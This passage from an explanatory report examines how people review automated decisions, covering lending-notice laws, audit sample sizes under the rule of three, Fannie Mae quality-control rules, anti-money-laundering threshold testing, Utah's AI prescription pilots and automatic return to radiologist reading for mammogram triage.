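TikTok's precision of 97.6% may be too high, because the company has previously counted every unchallenged decision as correct.

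### Reasons without a reviewer

US lending law entitles refused applicants to reasons for the decision, but not to review by a human. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender must generally notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses, it must give the main reasons or explain how to request them. The reasons must be specific, so the lender can't just say that the applicant failed to reach its required score.

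If the lender relied on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires it to name the credit bureau that supplied the report. The applicant can then get a free copy and dispute any errors. The bureau has to investigate, but the lender doesn't have to reconsider the loan.

| Law | Can software decide alone? | Does the person get reasons? | Can the person get a human? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
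| GDPR, Article 22 | Under three exceptions | An explanation on request | Yes, under the contract and consent exceptions |
| UK, since February 2026 | Usually | Information about the decision | Yes |
| DSA | Yes, for the first decision | Yes, with the decision | Yes, on complaint |
| US lending law | Yes | Yes, in a notice or on request | No |

A notice explaining why an application was refused can help people who would never have thought to appeal. The applicant whose lender confused her with a defaulter would learn that she was refused for missed payments, and would know she hadn't missed any. She could correct her credit report and apply again. If all one million refused applicants in the earlier example received these notices, many more errors might be found than the 10,000 that staff found through appeals.

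A lender's reasons for denying credit don't help an applicant much when the decision is wrong even though the facts are right. A nurse whose income fell during parental leave might receive an accurate notice that her income was too low, and she would have nothing to correct in her credit report. She needs a person who can take the leave into account, but US law doesn't require the lender to provide one.

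EU law has moved towards offering both. In February 2025, the Court of Justice ruled in favour of an Austrian customer whom a mobile phone company had refused a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The credit company, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, had to explain how it had used her data in terms she could understand, and a complicated formula would not be enough. It had to give any information it considered a trade secret to a regulator or court, which would decide how much she could see.

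California will introduce a limited right to a human in January 2027. Businesses that use software to replace human judgement in significant decisions, such as those about jobs or housing, will generally have to let people opt out. For many of these decisions, a business can instead offer an appeal to a qualified person who can overturn the result. Businesses have a reason to prefer the appeal, since an opt-out could require staff to decide the whole case. The rules will do little for most people refused loans, because California's privacy law exempts much of the financial data that lenders use.

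## Audits, staged release and automatic return to human review

An organisation learns from appeals only about the decisions people challenge. To learn about the rest, it can have staff check a random sample. It can also withdraw human review in stages, or set conditions that automatically restore it. These practices cost far less than reviewing every case, but they protect review only if nobody under pressure to save money can shrink the sample, skip a stage or loosen the conditions.

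### What a clean sample proves

Suppose auditors check n randomly chosen decisions and find no errors. If the true error rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After checking 3,000 cases and finding no errors, an organisation can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 1 in 1,000. If the auditors find one error in the 3,000, the limit rises to about 1 in 630.

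| Random cases checked, no errors found | Error rate probably below | Cost at $4 a check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 3% | $400 |
| 500 | 0.6% | $2,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | $12,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | $1.2 million |

Detecting rare harms requires very large audit samples. The German screening study found about one cancer per 5,800 scans tagged as normal. At that rate, an audit of 3,000 such scans would have a 60% chance of finding no cancer. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, radiologists would have to read about 17,400 scans, which would take one radiologist about 190 hours at the study's average speed.

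The rule also assumes that auditors notice every error. If they catch only half, finding no errors in 3,000 files shows only that the error rate is below about 1 in 500. A sample large enough for the whole system can still be too small for one group of people. If 2% of a lender's applicants are recent immigrants, a sample of 3,000 will include about 60 of them. Even if all 60 files are clean, the error rate for recent immigrants could be as high as 5%.

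An audit needs about the same number of cases however many decisions the system makes, so a growing lender can review a smaller share of its decisions and still track its error rate. If it grows from 100,000 decisions a year to a million and keeps checking 3,000, the upper limit the audit puts on its error rate stays at 1 in 1,000. But the share it checks falls from 3% to 0.3%, and the number of errors that could go unnoticed rises from about 100 to about 1,000.

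Random checks avoid the problem of selective labels, but they directly correct very few errors. If 0.5% of a million decisions are wrong, auditors who check 3,000 will find about 15 of the 5,000 errors. The rest stay uncorrected unless managers act on what the audit found.

### The checks Fannie Mae requires

Fannie Mae requires the lenders whose mortgages it buys to check a sample of their loans after closing. Under its *D1-3-01, Lender Post-Closing Quality Control Review Process* (2026), lenders can check either a random 10% of each month's loans or a statistical sample large enough to estimate the defect rate to within 2 percentage points with 95% confidence. Either way, a reviewer must go through the full file, and the lender must finish the whole process within 90 days of the month in which it paid out or bought the loan.

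The 10% option can require far more work than the statistical option. Suppose a lender closes 5,000 loans a month, and about 5% have defects. The 10% option would require 500 reviews a month. The statistical option would require about 450 reviews over six months, or 75 a month, if the lender can count six months of loans together, as the rule seems to allow. If the lender doubled in size, the 10% option would require twice as many reviews, while the number for the statistical option would barely change.

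Checks after closing come too late to stop a loan. Fannie Mae also requires checks before the lender pays out, when a reviewer can still correct a mistake or hold up the loan, so these count as human review. In March 2023 it introduced a minimum of 10% of the previous month's loans or 750 loans, whichever was lower, according to the accounting firm Baker Tilly. A lender closing 20,000 loans a month therefore had to check only 3.75% of them. Fannie Mae's *Selling Guide Part D, Ensuring Quality Control* (2025) added the option of checking 10% of the current month's expected loans.

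The minimum lasted about three years. In April 2026, Fannie Mae's *Selling Guide Announcement (SEL-2026-03)* (2026) removed it "in response to lender feedback", and lenders had to adopt the new rules by July. They must still check some loans before paying out, but they now choose how many. According to Fannie Mae's *D1-2-01, Lender Prefunding Quality Control Review Process* (2026), Fannie Mae can impose a minimum on a lender whose checks don't identify risk well enough. The 10% option for checks after closing didn't change.

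There is a reasonable case for the change, since a lender with few defects may gain little from checking one loan in ten and could do better by checking the income calculation on many self-employed borrowers' loans. But the same announcement removed the requirement to aim these checks at loans with a higher risk of errors or fraud. Lenders also no longer have to re-verify income data they got automatically from an approved supplier, so a mistake in that data could now get past both the original decision and the audit.

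Fannie Mae has more reason than a lender to want thorough checks, because it can lose money when a bad loan defaults. As of 2019 it also drew its own random sample of the loans it bought. This makes its rules a stronger safeguard than a sample size that a lender picks for itself. Even so, Fannie Mae reduced its requirements after the lenders who pay for the checks asked it to.

Sampling has exposed bad lending before. In 2006, Citigroup was buying about $50 billion of mortgages a year that other lenders had approved, and selling many of them to investors such as Fannie Mae. Richard Bowen, whose staff checked a small sample, told the US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission in 2010 that over 60% of the loans were defective, meaning they broke Citigroup's rules or lacked required documents. He warned his managers repeatedly. Citigroup bought even more mortgages from other lenders in 2007, when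 the defective share passed 80%.

The case shows that an audit can work correctly and still change nothing, but it isn't evidence about software, because people had approved those loans. Fannie Mae's current rules require lenders to compare their defect rate with a target at least every quarter, but each lender sets its own target. There seems to be no published case of a lender sending more loans to underwriters because its sample had too many defects.

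### Payments just below the alert threshold

Banks can use samples to check whether their anti-money-laundering software raises too few alerts. Suppose a bank's software flags customers who deposit more than $20,000 in cash in a month. Analysts investigate a random sample of customers who deposited between $15,000 and $20,000, as if the software had flagged them. If the analysts would report one in five to the authorities, the threshold is too high. If they would report one in 500, the bank can probably keep it.

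This is called below-threshold testing, or below-the-line testing. US federal rules require independent testing of a bank's money-laundering controls but don't set a sample size for this check, so the bank decides how much to do.

For several years, U.S. Bank capped the number of alerts its software could raise, based on how many its staff could handle. According to US prosecutors, its staff tested transactions below the alert threshold in 2011 and found that between 30% and 80% of them led to a report to the authorities. The bank stopped the testing, when it should have lifted the caps and hired more analysts.

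In February 2018, U.S. Bank agreed to pay $613 million in penalties over these and other failures. By then it had removed the caps, and when it re-examined old transactions without them, it filed more than 2,000 additional reports. The test had detected a real failure within a year or so, but review recovered only after regulators got involved.

The test can also miss suspicious transactions even when a bank does it honestly. Analysts usually sample transactions close to the threshold, because those are the most likely to be suspicious, so they would not have found the transactions that TD Bank left unmonitored.

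### Utah's acne prescriptions

Staged release starts with a person reviewing every case and reduces review as the system builds up a record. Utah is trying this with prescriptions in a one-year pilot that began on 5 October 2026. Software from Nolla Health prescribes acne creams and gels to adults without a doctor's appointment. It chooses from a list of approved treatments, using photos of the patient's face and answers to set questions. It can't prescribe pills or treat severe acne, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026).

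| Patients | What a physician does |
| --- | --- |
| First 100 | Approves each prescription before the patient gets it |
| Up to the 500th | Reviews prescriptions daily, after the software has issued them |
| After the 500th | Reviews a sample every week |

By the rule of three, 100 patients without a harmful prescription would show only that fewer than about 3% of prescriptions are harmful. After 500 such patients, the limit would be 0.6%. That may be good enough for common problems such as irritated skin. But if the software made a dangerous mistake with one patient in 1,000, there would be a 61% chance that none of the first 500 patients was affected.

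Nolla says clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the software's recommendations in earlier real cases. At that rate, physicians would disagree with up to four of the first 100 prescriptions. Many of those disagreements may be over which of two equally sensible creams to prescribe, so Utah and Nolla need to decide which ones count as errors before the agreement rate is a useful measure of safety.

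ASCO AI in Oncology describes stages that advance as more patients use the service, but it doesn't describe any result that would send the pilot back a stage. A rule for going back would be easy to write. Suppose physicians check 20 prescriptions a week, and every prescription again needs a physician's approval if they find at least two harmful ones in the same week. If 1% of prescriptions were harmful, the rule would be triggered by chance in about one week in 60. If the rate jumped to 10%, perhaps because an update had broken the photo analysis, there would be about a 60% chance of triggering the rule in the first week.

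Physicians' disagreements, patients' complaints and pharmacists' reports could all be reasons to tighten review, but the state's power to act on them is less clear. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) requires Nolla to follow a safety protocol that can change only if every party signs, including Nolla. This stops the company from cutting checks on its own, but also makes it harder for the state to add them. Officials claimed "absolute authority to modify or cancel" an earlier pilot if it missed safety benchmarks, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic*.

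Cost pressure will probably be strong. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the service starts at $4.99 a month. If a physician's time costs $150 an hour, a two-minute check uses up that entire fee.

The best protection may be the end date. Nolla's permission lasts 12 months, and unless the state extends it, the software loses its exemption from state licensing rules on 5 October 2027. Someone in government therefore has to make a decision for the reduced review to continue. That is close to the institutional oversight that Green proposes, particularly as the agreement also gives outside auditors access to the data. (The pilot may face other obstacles before then. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that it was unclear whether federal law allows software to prescribe or whether this software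 needs FDA review.)

### A pilot that stayed in its first stage

The Nolla pilot is too new to have published results, but an older pilot in Utah has published some. Early in 2026, the company Doctronic began using software to renew existing prescriptions for 192 drugs for chronic conditions. Accounts of the planned stages of review differ. *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, from the law firm Dinsmore, says a physician was to check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, then a random sample of about 10%. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes checks on the first 250 patients before renewal and on the next 1,000 afterwards.

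The pilot moved more slowly than a quick reading of either plan might suggest. After about three months, a licensed practitioner still had to authorise every renewal, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that this was still the case when Doctronic published five months of results in May.

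The software had recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and Doctronic's physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. For every 1,000 requests, the software would therefore have granted about 65 renewals that a physician wouldn't have. Doctronic rated the risk from the disagreements it analysed in its early reports as ranging from none to minor-to-moderate, and neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Those figures come from a small number of cases reviewed by the company's own physicians, and the state has started an independent review.

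The pilot is modest evidence that staged release can keep people involved, because physicians stopped some renewals that would have gone through in a later stage. But it isn't clear whether the pilot stayed in its first stage because of those disagreements or because it had too few patients to move on.

On 20 April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter about their concerns, and the board urged the state to halt the pilot. The state replied the next day in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) and kept the pilot going. Neither pilot yet offers an example of the state restoring review after reducing it.

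### Vara's automatic return to radiologists

Vara's monitoring system, ATMON, is meant to restore human review without waiting for a manager to decide. It works separately at each site that lets the software clear normal mammograms. According to Vara, it tracks changes in the X-ray equipment, the software's daily output, and the rates at which the site finds cancers and recalls women. It also tracks the site's operating point, the balance it has chosen between missed cancers and false alarms. If any of these moves outside set limits, radiologists go back to reading every scan at that site.

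Some failures would show up quickly. If the software normally clears 57% of a site's scans but clears 75% the day after the site installs a new X-ray machine, something has probably gone wrong, and the system can react before many women are affected.

A rise in missed cancers would be much harder to see. Suppose a site screens 2,000 women a month and normally finds about 13 cancers. At the German study's rates, the software would clear about 1,130 of the scans each month, and roughly once every five months it would clear one in which a radiologist would have found cancer. If it made this mistake ten times as often, the site would miss about two cancers a month. The number found each month would drop from 13 to between 11 and 12, which is well within normal monthly variation. The missed cancers might not be found until the women developed symptoms or came back for their next screening.

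Having radiologists read a random sample of the cleared scans would help. At the worse rate, they would need to read about 1,740 scans for a 95% chance of finding at least one cancer. One site would take months to collect that many even if radiologists read most of its cleared scans, so a programme would have to combine samples from many sites.

Vara says it has monitored every case since 2019, but its account gives no example of a site that returned to full reading. There may be none, because until this September the software was not certified to clear mammograms alone. The closest evidence comes from the British test of Google's software, which exposed a problem with the threshold before the software affected anyone's care. This is a good reason to run a silent stage before release.

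Vara has less freedom to weaken its monitoring than a shop has to cut its audits, because its certificate depends on that monitoring. It probably couldn't remove the monitoring without the certifier's agreement. It matters more whether Vara could widen the limits, since a programme short of radiologists would have a strong reason to ask for this.

### Would enough radiologists be there?

An automatic return to full reading works only if somebody is available to do it. At the speeds in the German study, two radiologists reading the 1,130 or so scans that the software used to clear at one site would need about 25 hours a month between them. That would raise the site's total reading time by about three-quarters, but colleagues elsewhere could probably cover the extra work for a few weeks.

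A problem that affected every site at once, such as a faulty update, would be much more serious. The German sites that use Vara's software screen 250,000 women a month. If they had all adopted autonomous triage, a general return to full reading would add about 3,100 hours of reading a month, or full-time work for about 20 radiologists. Germany has many more radiologists than that, but they have little time to spare because of the same shortage that is meant to justify autonomous triage, and after a few years some may be out of practice.

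If nobody could do the extra reading, managers would have to choose between delaying thousands of women's results, perhaps by weeks, and letting the software keep running outside its limits.

A programme could hold drills to find out in advance whether staff would be available for a return to full reading. Once a year, without warning, each site could return to full reading for a week. At a site that screens 2,000 women a month, this would take about six extra hours of radiologists' time. The drill would also keep radiologists in practice, and they would read about 260 scans that the software would otherwise have cleared alone.
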